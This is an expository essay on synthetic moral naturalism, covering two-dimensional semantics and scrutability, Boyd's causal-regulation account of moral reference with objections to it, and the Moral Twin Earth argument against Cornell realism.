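# Synthetic moral naturalism and its two-dimensional reconstruction

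## What are a posteriori identities, primary intensions and scrutability?

Synthetic moral naturalism is a position in metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Its defenders hold that moral properties such as goodness and rightness are natural properties, and that nobody can find out which ones just by reflecting on what moral words mean. The standard comparison is with water. People used the word "water" competently long before chemists discovered that water is H2O. Synthetic naturalists think that people who use the word "good" may similarly be talking about a natural property whose nature nobody has yet discovered.

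How much the comparison with water can support depends on how the water case works, which philosophers have studied in detail since the 1970s. People needed experience to learn that water is H2O. But according to two-dimensional semantics, a theory that came out of this work, an ideal reasoner could infer that water is H2O from a complete description of the world that never uses the word "water". The inference would be a priori, meaning that the justification for its steps would not depend on experience. If "good" and "right" work the same way, such a reasoner could also infer a priori what is good and right from a complete non-moral description of the world.

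### Two kinds of moral naturalism

Moral naturalists agree that there are objective moral facts and that these facts are natural. Philosophers often struggle to say what makes a fact natural, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) acknowledges. Some tie naturalness to causal or explanatory power, and others to the empirical methods people use to investigate a fact.

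Analytic naturalists hold that reflection on the meaning of moral terms can yield an analysis of them in non-moral terms. Suppose "good" meant "pleasurable". Then "Pleasure is good" would be true by virtue of meaning and knowable a priori. "It is good to help others" would still be an empirical claim, because someone would have to find out whether helping others is pleasurable. Synthetic naturalists deny that any such analysis exists. They hold that people need experience to learn even the general claims that link moral properties to natural ones.

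G. E. Moore's open question argument, published in 1903, pushed many naturalists towards synthetic naturalism. Moore argued that, for any natural property N, such as conduciveness to human welfare, a competent speaker can agree that something has N and still sensibly ask whether it is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can wonder whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. Moore concluded that goodness and N are different properties, and naturalists who accepted his observation about words needed a way to resist this conclusion about properties.

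David Brink traced the gap to the assumption that two terms pick out the same property only if they mean the same, which he named the semantic test for properties. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, since it took a discovery to connect them, but being water and being H2O are one property. Brink is claiming more than that the two terms apply to the same things. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but express different properties.

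Naturalists may not have had to give up on analysis. Michael Smith objected that Moore's reasoning would rule out every informative analysis of any concept, because it relies on the assumption that all truths of meaning are obvious. Stephen Finlay added that if "good" has a correct analysis, every other proposed analysis is false and will leave an open question, so an analytic naturalist should expect a long run of open questions. Moore's argument motivated synthetic naturalism more than it proved analytic naturalism false.

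### Water and rigid designation

An a posteriori identity is a true identity that people can know only through experience. The standard example is "water is H2O", which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made important. Kripke argued that this identity is necessary as well as empirical, so there is no possible world in which water is something else. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Before Kripke and Putnam, it was natural to assume that whatever people learn by experience could have been otherwise.

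The argument relies on rigid designators, which are terms that refer to the same thing or property in every counterfactual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* illustrates this with tennis. "The greatest tennis player of all time" is not rigid, because with a little bad luck Roger Federer would have missed the title and somebody else would fit the description. The name "Roger Federer" is rigid, because when we ask what would have happened if Federer had never picked up a racket, we are still asking about him. If "water" and "H2O" are both rigid and refer to the same substance in the actual world, then they refer to the same substance in every world. The identity is then necessary, even though it took chemistry to discover it.

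Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment supports the claim that "water" is rigid. Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the clear, drinkable liquid in its lakes and rivers has a different and complicated chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water". Putnam concluded that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, and that this was already true centuries ago, when nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. A visitor from Earth who learned the chemistry should say that Twin Earth has no water, only something that looks like it. Most philosophers of language have accepted this conclusion, and synthetic naturalists rely on it, though John Searle thought it more plausible to let "water" cover any liquid with the familiar properties.

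If water could not have been anything but H2O, we still need to explain what people were unsure about before they knew the chemistry. For all they knew, the lakes were full of XYZ. That possibility concerns how the world might turn out to be, rather than how it might have been. Two-dimensional semantics tries to keep track of both kinds of possibility.

### The table for "water"

We can evaluate a possible world in two ways. To consider it as actual is to suppose that it is how things really are. To consider it as counterfactual is to hold the real world fixed and ask what would have been the case. English marks the difference fairly well. "If the lakes are full of XYZ, then water is XYZ" sounds right, but "If the lakes had been full of XYZ, then water would have been XYZ" sounds wrong to anyone who agrees with Putnam that the lakes would then have been full of something other than water.

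A small table records both kinds of judgement. The rows are worlds considered as actual and the columns are worlds considered as counterfactual. Each cell contains what "water" picks out in the column's world on the supposition that the row's world is the real one. (Putnam placed Twin Earth elsewhere in our own universe. For the table it is simpler to treat it as a separate possible world.)

| | Earth as counterfactual | Twin Earth as counterfactual |
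|---|---|---|
| **Earth as actual** | H2O | H2O |
| **Twin Earth as actual** | XYZ | XYZ |

In the top row, chemists are right and our lakes hold H2O. "Water" then picks out H2O, even when we use it to describe a world with XYZ in the lakes. In the bottom row, chemists are all mistaken and the liquid around us is and always was XYZ. Water is then XYZ, and if the lakes had held H2O, they would not have held water. Each row is constant because "water" is rigid, but the rows differ because what the word refers to depends on what is actually in our lakes.

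The secondary intension of a term is the function from worlds considered as counterfactual to what the term picks out there, given how the actual world is. Since we live on Earth, the secondary intension of "water" is the top row (H2O, H2O). The primary intension is the function from worlds considered as actual to what the term picks out there. For "water", it is the diagonal from top left to bottom right (H2O, XYZ). If *f*(*v*, *w*) is what a term picks out in world *w* when *v* is actual, and @ is the real world, then the secondary intension takes each *w* to *f*(@, *w*), and the primary intension takes each *v* to *f*(*v*, *v*). Frank Jackson, who developed one of the two best-known versions of the theory, calls the secondary intension the C-intension, for "counterfactual", and the primary intension the A-intension, for "actual".

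The table for "H2O" has H2O in all four cells, so it matches the table for "water" in the top row but not on the diagonal. On this theory, "Water is H2O" is necessary because it is true across the top row, but it is false at Twin Earth on the diagonal, and so not a priori. David Chalmers, who developed the other well-known version of the theory, holds in *Two-Dimensional Semantics* that a sentence is necessary if and only if its secondary intension is true at every world, and a priori if and only if its primary intension is true at every world considered as actual. A necessary truth that people can know only by experience meets the first condition but not the second.

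A term's reference-fixing condition determines the entries on the diagonal. This is the condition a thing or property must meet, in the world taken as actual, to be what the term refers to. For "water" it is roughly *being the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes and rivers around here*, and our grasp of it takes us from a supposition about the lakes to a verdict about water. *Commentary on Frank Jackson's From Metaphysics to Ethics* (Balog, 2001) explains that, on Kripke's view, such a description fixes what "water" refers to without having the same meaning as the word. For example, H2O would still have been water on a planet so cold that none of it was ever liquid.

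The phrase "around here" refers to different places for different speakers. If a universe contained both an H2O planet and an XYZ planet, a description of it that left out our location would not determine which liquid is water for us. Two-dimensional semanticists therefore put centred worlds in the rows. A centred world is a possible world with a marked speaker and time, which determine what "I", "now" and "our use" refer to. In the universe with both planets, "water" picks out H2O if the marked speaker is on the H2O planet and XYZ if the speaker is on the XYZ planet.

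Chalmers uses the diagonal to represent what *we*, with our present understanding of a word, should conclude if a given world is the real one. The world need not contain any speakers. If the only thing in existence were a lump of salt, "language exists" would be false, even though nobody would be there to say it. This use of the diagonal is easily confused with a record of what people in other worlds mean by the word, which is roughly how Robert Stalnaker uses two-dimensional tables. His reading works well for representing how much a listener understands of what a speaker is saying, but it loses the link with the a priori, because even "1 + 1 = 2" comes out false at a world whose inhabitants use the numerals for other numbers. The difference will matter for moral words, because whether people elsewhere use "good" for another property and whether we should call that property good are separate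 questions.

### Scrutability

Primary intensions presuppose that a speaker who knew enough about the world could tell what her words apply to. Chalmers calls this idea scrutability. In *Constructing the World* (2012) he introduces it through Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the position of every particle and all the laws of nature, and is supposed to be able to work out everything else. The demon knows too little to do this, because the present state of the world leaves the future open if physics is not deterministic, and a demon that has never seen colours may not know what it is like to see red. Chalmers therefore gives it more information and asks what it could work out without further observation. A truth S is a priori scrutable from a base description D if one can know "if D, then S" a priori. The scrutability thesis is that there is a compact base, one that uses only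 a limited range of concepts, from which every truth is scrutable.

Chalmers's favoured base is PQTI, which he and Jackson build up in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001) by asking what a purely physical description would leave undecided.

- P is the physical truths, including the laws of physics. (The 2012 book adds truths about the size, shape and motion of large objects.)
- Q is the truths about experience, about what it is like to be each conscious subject at each time. Whether an object is red or hot arguably depends on the experiences it tends to cause, so without Q even these everyday facts might stay open.
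- T is a "that's all" truth. Nothing in P and Q excludes some extra angels whom physics leaves out; T says that the world contains no more than P and Q require.
- I is the truths about who and when one is. Chalmers and Jackson compare it to a "you are here" marker on a map, and it does the same job as the centre of a centred world.

If the base D contained the sentence "water is H2O", scrutability would be trivial. In *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, Chalmers therefore excludes the word "water" and closely related words from D when the truths in question are about water. D may include the truth that collections of H2O molecules fill the lakes, fall as rain, look transparent and quench thirst, but not the truth that they are water.

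Let D be PQTI for a speaker on Earth. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. If D, then the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes and rivers around here is H2O.
2. If there is such a liquid around here, then water is that liquid.
3. So if D, then water is H2O.

Step 1 needs no observation, since D already contains all the relevant chemistry and geography. Step 2 states the reference-fixing condition, which a competent speaker knows a priori, provided the two-dimensional account of "water" is right. The conclusion, "if D, then water is H2O", is therefore also a priori. But "water is H2O" is not a priori, because to assert it outright the speaker has to know that D is true, and she can learn that only from experience.

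Let D* be the corresponding description for a speaker on Twin Earth. "If D*, then water is XYZ" is a priori by the same reasoning, although Kripke would say that water could not have been XYZ. The two claims are consistent because the conditional is about how things may turn out to be, while Kripke's claim is about how they might have been. Such conditionals are a priori only if the description is full enough. "If this glass contains H2O, it contains water" is not a priori, because the antecedent does not include the information that H2O is the stuff in the lakes.

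The description in step 2 is a simplification. Any short formula for "water" will probably have a counterexample, and Chalmers and Jackson do not think scrutability requires a definition. Their example is knowledge. In a well-known kind of case due to Edmund Gettier, Smith has good reason to believe, falsely, that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, and by luck Brown is in Barcelona. Readers can tell that Smith's belief is true and justified but is not knowledge, even though the description never says whether he knows it. Yet after decades of trying, nobody has produced a definition of "knowledge" that covers all such cases. We can therefore reach a priori verdicts about cases without having a definition. This matters for ethics because Moore's argument is directed at definitions of "good". A description of the world might imply a priori that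 an act is good even if "good" has no definition.

To argue that scrutability holds even for water, Chalmers imagines a "Cosmoscope", a device that stores all the information in PQTI and lets its user zoom in on any place or time and sample anyone's experience. A reasonably intelligent person could use it to find out who Jack the Ripper was, and surely what is in the lakes. This shows at most that the user could know the conditionals, since she might draw on background knowledge. To show that they are a priori, Chalmers adds the frontloading argument. Suppose she needs further evidence E to get from D to a conclusion M. E can be moved into the antecedent, so that she can know "if D and E, then M" without relying on E. If D already implies E a priori, E is redundant and "if D, then M" is a priori as well.

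Donaldson (2014), in a review of *Constructing the World*, finds the case for frontloading powerful but thinks opponents could reply that some ways of gaining knowledge do not work under a mere supposition, or that nobody can suspend judgement on all her evidence at once. Heck argues in *The Frontloading Argument* that the argument cannot establish the conclusion Chalmers wants. Balog objects that Jackson's argument for a priori truths works only if some inferences constitute a concept and others merely accompany it, so that "cats are animals" is a priori and "cats have fleas" is not. She argues that this distinction already assumes that some truths are a priori. Ned Block and Stalnaker, to whom Chalmers and Jackson were replying, deny that physical truths imply truths about water a priori.

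These objections are serious, and the water case is less settled than its use as a textbook example suggests. But it is still the theory's most favourable case, and it makes sense to grant it when considering the moral question and see how much follows.

### From "water" to "good"

The same holds for "good" and "right" only if they have a reference-fixing condition that a competent speaker can know a priori. A non-moral description of the world must also be able to show that some property meets this condition. Causal theories of reference offer a candidate. Jackson suggests that a speaker might use "water" to refer to whatever natural kind has been the dominant cause of her community's past use of the word, rather than to whatever meets the condition about lakes and rivers. Richard Boyd's theory that a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use provides a similar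 condition for "good".

Suppose that this condition is correct and that speakers can know it a priori. A complete non-moral description D would then specify which property, N, regulates our use of "good". "If D, then goodness is N" would be a priori, while "goodness is N" would remain an empirical discovery, as synthetic naturalists claim. Moore's question would stay open to anyone who did not know D, but an ideal reasoner who knew D could settle it.

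Chalmers and Jackson claim less than this. They defend their thesis for truths about things like water and life, and expressly set evaluative truths aside. Chalmers counts moral truths among the hard cases and is prepared to add moral principles to the base if it turns out to need them. That would preserve scrutability, but the base would no longer be a non-moral description, which is what makes the thesis interesting for ethics. Whether a naturalist can avoid adding moral principles depends first on whether causal regulation connects a moral word to a natural property.

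## How does causal regulation connect a moral word to a natural property?

The core claim of Cornell realism is that a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use. Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink developed this form of synthetic naturalism in the 1980s, when they were working or studying at Cornell. Its classic statement is Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). Boyd modelled his account of "good" on his account of scientific words, because he thought scientists had often talked about real things while holding badly mistaken views of them. Newtonians were wrong about the structure of space and time, but they were still talking about mass and energy. People with badly mistaken moral views may likewise be talking about goodness.

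### Boyd's condition for reference

On Boyd's theory, a term *t* refers to a kind or property *k* if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with *t* approximately true of *k*. When this condition holds, *k* regulates the use of *t*. Boyd offered this condition as a rough statement for normal cases.

The mechanisms connect the property to what people say. In the case of the word "gold", goldsmiths have tests that gold passes and most other metals fail, teachers pass on roughly true beliefs about gold, and everyone else defers to the goldsmiths in doubtful cases. If a trader calls a lump of pyrite "gold", he will sooner or later learn of his mistake from an acid test. Gold regulates the word in the sense that the test works because of how gold behaves.

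What people say about *k* can tend toward approximate truth over time even when many of their current beliefs are false. Before Darwin, religious ideas led biologists into serious errors about species, but continued study of plants and animals gradually corrected them. Approximate truth requires only that people's statements come close enough to the truth about *k* for later inquirers to build on them. Boyd added that the use of *t* must give people significant "epistemic access" to *k*, which means that it helps them find out about *k*, and that it must not do the same for other kinds. Otherwise "gold" might refer to metal in general, because much of what people say about gold is true of other metals.

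Kripke's work on names suggests a different picture, in which someone first names a thing and later speakers inherit the reference. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, describe Boyd's theory in these terms, as a chain that leads back to a word's first use. Brink, who credited the point to John G. Bennett, worried that under such a theory historians would have to settle moral disputes by finding out what the first users of "right" meant to pick out. Brogaard and Slote reply on Boyd's behalf that nobody deliberately named goodness; people unconsciously track whatever satisfies their needs, and it takes ethical inquiry to work out what those needs are. Boyd's own condition supports a simpler reply. It concerns how a property continues to correct what people say, so the first use of a word has no special authority.

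### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Boyd modelled goodness on health and biological species, which he described as homeostatic property clusters. He did not expect it to have a single shared structure, as all samples of water do. In a homeostatic property cluster, several properties tend to occur together because some of them favour the others, because underlying mechanisms hold them together, or both. The cluster as a whole has important effects, so a word for it is useful in explanation and prediction. People have to discover which properties and mechanisms are in the cluster, because reflecting on the word will not produce a list of them.

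Members of a species, for instance, share features of anatomy and behaviour, and interbreeding helps keep those features together. Some individuals lack some of the features, and while one species is splitting into two, some populations don't clearly belong to either. Boyd thought that a sharper definition of the species would hide the variation that evolution depends on. Similarly, he thought that some of the hardest moral dilemmas, especially the contrived ones philosophers discuss, may have no answer because they fall on the blurred edge of the cluster.

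Boyd's proposed cluster for goodness consists of things that satisfy important human needs. Some of the needs are physical or medical. Others are probably social and psychological, such as the needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. Boyd claims that in moderation these goods support one another, both within one person's life and across a society, so that satisfying one person's needs tends to help satisfy other people's. Certain social mechanisms help to keep the goods together. Boyd's tentative list of these mechanisms includes mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, courtesy and access to education. On this account, goodness is the cluster of goods together with the mechanisms that sustain it. Actions, policies and character traits are good to the extent that they promote the goods or strengthen the mechanisms.

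Boyd called this view homeostatic consequentialism and offered it as a worked example. He thought that defenders of other plausible moral theories could use the same account of reference. He acknowledged that the theory depends on an optimistic claim about human beings, namely that human goods support one another well enough to form a single stable balance. There might instead be two or more stable ways of balancing them, each of which sacrifices something that people now regard as morally essential. "Good" would then refer partly to each balance, and moral realism as Boyd defined it would be false.

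### How moral beliefs get corrected

If goodness regulates the word "good", people's moral beliefs should tend to improve. In the usual method of moral inquiry, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people adjust their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. This does not obviously improve their beliefs. Critics object that it only makes what people already believe more consistent.

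Boyd answered that scientists do the same thing. They rely on existing theories to design instruments, choose which hypotheses to test and decide what counts as good evidence. Their method leads towards the truth only because the theories they start from are already roughly true. Chemistry began to progress, he argued, when seventeenth-century chemists guessed that the behaviour of substances depends on tiny stable particles. That guess was enough to point later research in the right direction, even though they were wrong about almost everything else.

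Moral inquiry needs a similar starting point, and Boyd thought it had a better one. The chemists' guess was lucky, whereas evolution and ordinary psychology make it unsurprising that people can recognise many of their own and others' needs. Most people have probably believed that morality comes from God, which Boyd considered a serious mistake, but this need not have stopped them from learning about morality. Biologists who believed that God had designed every animal still learned a great deal of anatomy.

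Boyd also needed something in ethics to play the part that observation plays in science, and his answer was observation itself. People can observe themselves and how others are faring. Sympathy helps them judge how well off someone is, and usually it also makes them care. Boyd accepted that understanding does not guarantee concern, since a nonhuman reasoner might understand the facts about goodness through a theory of human psychology and be completely indifferent to them.

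Political and social changes serve as the experiments in moral inquiry. Boyd's example is that people could appreciate how morally peculiar slavery was only after learning from the first democracies.

Imagine a farming society in which a few hereditary families decide who gets land and water. Almost everyone believes this arrangement is good, because they think ordinary people cannot govern themselves and do not want to. They also believe, correctly, that hunger, loneliness and constant fear are bad. Then an epidemic kills the ruling families in one valley, and the villagers have to divide up the water themselves, which they do at weekly meetings. Fewer crops fail, old feuds die down, and people who had never had a say turn out to care a great deal about having one. Relatives from other valleys see this and start their own meetings. Two generations later, people call the meetings good and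 no longer believe that villagers do not want a say.

The new belief also changes what the villagers notice. Bonded labourers still cannot attend, and the villagers justify this with the same claim that the ruling families once made about the villagers themselves. Some villagers begin to doubt the claim and ask the labourers about it.

The satisfaction of human needs helped cause each of these changes. If the meetings had led to famine and feuding, people would probably not have come to call them good. Nobody in the valley needed a theory of goodness for this to happen, just as the trader did not need to know chemistry for the acid test to correct him.

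Someone might object that in the early days the interests of the ruling families regulated the word. Boyd discussed a real case of this kind, the sixteenth-century doctrine of the divine right of kings. He agreed that the interests of kings and aristocrats explained why people accepted the doctrine, but argued that it could serve those interests only because people already connected talk of rights with real human needs. Otherwise, telling them that the king had a right to rule would not have won them over. This is a good argument that human needs regulate part of the use of moral words. It does not show that they regulate it more than power, social cohesion or approval do, and Boyd's condition requires that the word give access to one property and not to others.

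Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, doubts that moral history contains the kind of success that supports realism about science. He imagines telling Plato and Aristotle what has changed since their time. Hearing about aeroplanes and modern medicine would convince them that our scientists had got something right, because they already knew that flying is hard. But the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy would leave Aristotle unimpressed and Plato appalled. We count these changes as progress because of moral views we now hold. Lenman points out that if people had come to like slavery more and more, they would look back on that as progress too.

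This objection bears directly on Boyd's later work. By Lenman's account, Boyd argued in 2003 that moral words refer to whatever properties best explain the success of moral practice, so he needs a standard of success that does not assume his moral theory. In 1988 Boyd had partly answered a related charge of circularity by proposing to ask, for each moral theory plausible today, what its defenders should say about when people have been in contact with moral truth and when they have gone wrong. If the answers largely agree, a realist can rely on the agreement without choosing among the theories. However, Boyd selected the plausible theories by present-day standards, which already exclude Aristotle's view of slavery. Lenman's objection therefore survives in a weaker form. The villagers can observe that fewer crops fail, and even the old ruling families would have called that a success. But an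 aristocrat who thinks obedience matters more than having a say will not accept the rest of the story as a correction.

### Moral facts as explanations

Goodness can regulate how we use a word only if goodness has effects. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that we do not need moral facts to explain any of our observations. If someone judges that an act is wrong, her upbringing and psychology seem to explain the judgement, whether or not the act is wrong.

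Sturgeon replied in 1985 that people explain things by moral facts all the time. We believe that Hitler was morally depraved partly because he was. His depravity helps to explain what he did, and what he did explains our belief. Sturgeon supported this with a counterfactual test: if Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have acted as he did, and we would not have believed that he was. Harman could answer that Hitler's beliefs and desires fully explain what he did. But according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Sturgeon thought that having those beliefs and desires was what made Hitler depraved, so they do not compete with his depravity as an explanation.

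A property can pass the counterfactual test without causing anything, because it may merely vary along with the cause. Harman pressed this point, and Sturgeon added that moral facts get their causal powers from the natural facts that make them up. Oliveira and Perrine, in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, compare this with pain. Many different physical states can amount to being in pain. Someone who could describe only those states would miss what they have in common, and would struggle to predict that an injured runner in an unfamiliar physical state is about to stop. Cornell realists say that moral words pick out similar patterns. If we know that someone is depraved, we can predict roughly how she will behave in a situation no one has been in before.

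These explanations do not settle the dispute about realism. People with very different metaethical views might agree that unjust treatment of workers brought about the Russian Revolution of 1917. Sinclair, who gives this example, argues that even expressivists, who hold that the main function of moral claims is to express attitudes, can use such explanations. Sturgeon's examples do show that Harman cannot simply assume that moral facts explain nothing.

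### Natural properties without non-moral names

"Moral properties are natural properties" can mean two things. On the stronger reading, goodness is identical to a property we could name without moral words. Peter Railton, whom many count among the Cornell realists, offers such an identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies what is good for a person with what a fully informed version of that person would choose. If Lonnie feels ill and doesn't know that dehydration is the cause, clear fluids are good for him because a fully informed Lonnie would choose to drink them.

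On the weaker reading, moral facts are nothing over and above natural facts, but moral words may have no equivalent in non-moral vocabulary. Sturgeon argued that naturalists are committed only to this. Boyd agreed that goodness could be a physical property without having a definition in physical terms. He did describe the cluster in mostly non-moral words, but left the list for future research to complete.

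If only the weaker claim is true, nobody may ever be able to state an identity of the form "goodness is N", where N is a non-moral term. That alone would not prevent an ideal reasoner from inferring moral truths from a complete non-moral description, because the Gettier case suggests that she might not need a definition. But she would need some condition that connects the word "good" to the facts in the description.

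### Whether moral explanations count as science

Oliveira and Perrine grant that moral properties figure in useful explanations, but deny that this makes them natural. On their view, a naturalist believes in whatever the correct scientific account of the world requires. They argue that science has this authority because researchers test one another's explanations and aim at accuracy and unity, even when the result takes decades to establish and most people cannot understand it. Everyday explanations do not have to meet these standards. Pain qualifies as natural because biologists and psychologists use it in their theories, not because it is useful in ordinary conversation.

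Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, thinks that even non-naturalists should be open to the idea that moral properties have a causal role. If he is right, a causal role is not enough to show that a property is natural. Cornell realists need a further argument that natural facts make up the moral ones.

Oliveira and Perrine also offer two reasons to think that moral properties are not natural. First, they argue that scientific discoveries lead to breakthroughs in our knowledge of natural properties but not of moral ones. Opposition to slavery and the civil rights movements did not result from laboratory research, and nobody learned how to treat other people from the theory of relativity. Second, they argue that nobody knows what experiment would test Rawls's theory of justice or the claim that it is wrong to torture animals for fun.

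Boyd has a good reply to the point about breakthroughs. He compared ethics with history and social theory, and his experiments are political ones, so the lack of a link to laboratories is a weak objection. He also held that most moral disagreements about actual cases depend on disagreements about non-moral facts, such as what people are like or whether there are gods. Defenders of slavery often made false claims about the abilities of enslaved people, and evidence against those claims was relevant to the moral question.

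If goodness is Boyd's cluster, researchers can test whether a policy is good by finding out whether it satisfies people's needs and keeps the goods in balance. Oliveira and Perrine consider a similar proposal about envy and object that a psychologist could accept all the data about how envious people behave and still deny that they have any moral property. But someone could also accept that a glass contains H2O and deny that it contains water, so the possibility of such a denial does not refute an identity that can be known only with the help of experience. It does show that establishing the identity takes a theory of reference, not measurements of people's needs.

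### Brink's variant and the charge of inconsistency

Brink gave speakers' intentions a role in fixing reference. In his view, people who use moral words intend to pick out whichever properties of people, actions and institutions play an important part in interpersonal justification, that is, in justifying these things to one another. Later speakers inherit this intention because they mean to continue the same inquiry. A hedonist and a Kantian can therefore disagree about a shared subject even if they apply "right" by different standards. Brink wanted this result partly because of Moral Twin Earth, an imagined planet where a different natural property regulates moral words.

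Brink also changed the account of regulation. On his view, the regulating property is the one that would guide a speaker's use of "right" if her beliefs were in dialectical equilibrium, his version of reflective equilibrium. Her actual usage does not settle which property that is, because it may be confused or corrupt. A speaker might also discover her intentions by reflection, which makes Brink's variant more promising than Boyd's for anyone who wants a reference-fixing condition that is knowable a priori. But if "justification" is itself a moral notion, a non-moral description of the world may not reveal which property meets the condition.

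Brogaard and Slote argue that this variant is not a form of realism. They derive from it the principle that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if a suitably placed person would believe it right if her beliefs were in dialectical equilibrium. This principle has the same form as an anti-realist theory of truth, on which truth is what someone would believe in ideal circumstances.

They add that the principle has strange results if it applies to too many claims. Let Q be the statement that some suitably placed person is in equilibrium, and suppose Q counts as a moral claim. Then Q is true if and only if, were Q true, that person would believe Q.

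1. Suppose Q is true. By the principle, she would believe Q if Q were true, and since Q is true, she does believe it.
2. This reasoning holds in every possible world, so in every world, if Q were true, she would believe it.
3. By the principle again, Q is true in every world.

A suitably placed believer would then have to exist necessarily. No human being does, so the believer would have to be something like God. Brogaard and Slote concede that Brink can avoid this conclusion by denying that Q is a moral claim. That denial seems right, since Q is about someone's state of mind.

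The original principle is a greater threat, but the derivation seems to have a gap. Brogaard and Slote consider circumstances in which a property N regulates a person's use of "right" and she believes that a certain act has N. Brink's account implies that in equilibrium she would call the act right. But the act is right only if it really has N, and her belief that it does could be false even if it fits perfectly with her other beliefs. Brogaard and Slote also report an anonymous reviewer's objection that even if rightness and ideal belief always go together, some third factor might explain why. They are sceptical, but they admit that two conditions can be necessarily equivalent without either defining the other, as with equal sides and equal angles in a triangle. A realist can accept the equivalence and say that people in equilibrium would believe an act right because it is right.

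Brogaard and Slote's other argument concerns words such as "human" that, in some uses, both describe and evaluate. Kate thinks that all human beings have inalienable rights. Carl thinks that people who commit extremely cruel acts no longer count as human in the morally relevant sense. Brogaard and Slote conclude that Kate and Carl mean different things by "human" and so are not debating the same subject. Brogaard and Slote then imagine two communities, one that shares Kate's view and one that shares Carl's. "The death penalty is wrong" would be true in Kate's community and false in Carl's, which is relativism.

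Boyd and Brink would both deny that Kate and Carl must be talking about different things. For Boyd, two people can apply different definitions and still refer to the same kind. Brogaard and Slote answer that most people in each community regard their own standards as justifiable to others, and that this is all Brink requires. But Brink requires this for a judgement to count as moral, and he does not say that it makes the judgement true. Carl's neighbours could be wrong to think they can justify their standards to everyone, including the people they execute.

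Brogaard and Slote attribute the problem to the Cornell realists' wish to use the methods of science in ethics. They say that finding out why an act is wrong takes careful reflection rather than empirical investigation or archival research. Boyd would reject this contrast because he thinks careful reflection is part of empirical inquiry. The villagers needed both reflection and investigation when they wondered whether to exclude the labourers.

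The view that Brogaard and Slote prefer is also naturalist and realist, but it yields moral truths a priori. Kripke suggested that we fix the reference of "red" as whatever in objects typically causes experiences of red, which scientists must then discover. Following Slote's earlier work, Brogaard and Slote fix the reference of "morally good" as whatever in people and their actions causes a certain kind of approval. This approval consists in being warmed, through empathy, by someone's warmth towards another person. They argue that only such warmth could cause this approval, so we can know by reflection alone that moral goodness is warmth or caring. This conclusion follows from their condition only because their account of approval already includes warmth, so anyone who doubts that goodness is warmth will also doubt that the condition fixes the reference of "good".

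### Which of Boyd's claims are empirical

Boyd called the claim that "good" refers to his cluster of human goods "a complex and controversial philosophical and empirical hypothesis". He drew on evolution, psychology and history to support the claim that these goods regulate our use of the word. Someone who hopes to derive moral truths a priori from a description of the world can accept that both claims are empirical, because the description would include the relevant facts about human beings and their language.

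The third claim is the general condition for reference, that a word refers to whatever property regulates its use. The a priori route through causal regulation works only if this condition, or something like it for moral words, can be known a priori. Boyd gave no argument that it can, and his other views suggest that he would have denied it. He doubted that there are any significant conceptual truths, regarded philosophy as continuous with the sciences, and took reference to be part of the study of knowledge, which he considered empirical.

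Some of Boyd's evidence is the kind that two-dimensional semanticists also use. He appealed to the judgement that Newtonians were talking about mass, and he observed that we recognise moral words in foreign languages by their place in discussions of human goods and harms. Chalmers or Jackson could treat such judgements as signs of what a speaker knows by understanding the word. Boyd could reply that they are more like an experienced chemist's hunches, which are worth trusting because of the theories the chemist has learned, but which new evidence could overturn.

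## Does causal regulation assign moral words the right reference?

Boyd trusted the judgement that Newtonians were talking about mass despite their mistakes. In a series of papers that began in 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used the same kind of judgement against him. They argued that if causal regulation fixed what moral words refer to, people who plainly disagree about morality would be talking about different things.

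Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, attack the thesis that each moral term rigidly designates the natural property that uniquely regulates its use by human beings. They assembled the thesis from Boyd's brief remarks about moral language and allow that he may not have meant moral terms to be rigid.

### Moral Twin Earth

Moral Twin Earth has the same geography as Earth, and its inhabitants speak a language that sounds exactly like English. They use "right" and "wrong" to judge actions, people and institutions. They usually do what they judge to be right, give such judgements special weight in deciding what to do, and feel guilty when they do what they call wrong. But different properties regulate the moral words on the two planets. On Earth, let us suppose, "right" is regulated by a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness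 overall. On Moral Twin Earth, the regulating property is the deontological one of keeping to certain duties even when breaking them would do more good.

Suppose Ana promises a dying friend that she will spend his savings on a monument to him. After his death she secretly gives the money to a children's hospital, where it does far more good. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling both know the whole story, but the Earthling says, "Ana acted rightly," and the Twin Earthling says, "Ana did not act rightly." If the thesis is correct, both statements are true, because the Earthling has said that the gift produced the most happiness and the Twin Earthling has said that Ana violated her duties.

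Suppose a chemist from Earth says "Water is H2O" and one from Putnam's Twin Earth says "Water is not H2O". Once they find out what is in each other's lakes, they have nothing left to argue about, whereas the argument over Ana would go on. Horgan and Timmons think that if the two peoples met, traded and learned each other's languages, they would translate each other's moral words and debate morality. It seems far more natural to say that they hold different moral theories than that they mean different things.

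The argument runs as follows:

1. If each moral term rigidly designates the natural property that uniquely regulates its use, then "right" refers to different properties on the two planets.
2. If "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, the two speakers do not contradict each other about Ana.
3. The two speakers do contradict each other about Ana.
4. So it is not the case that each moral term rigidly designates the natural property that uniquely regulates its use.

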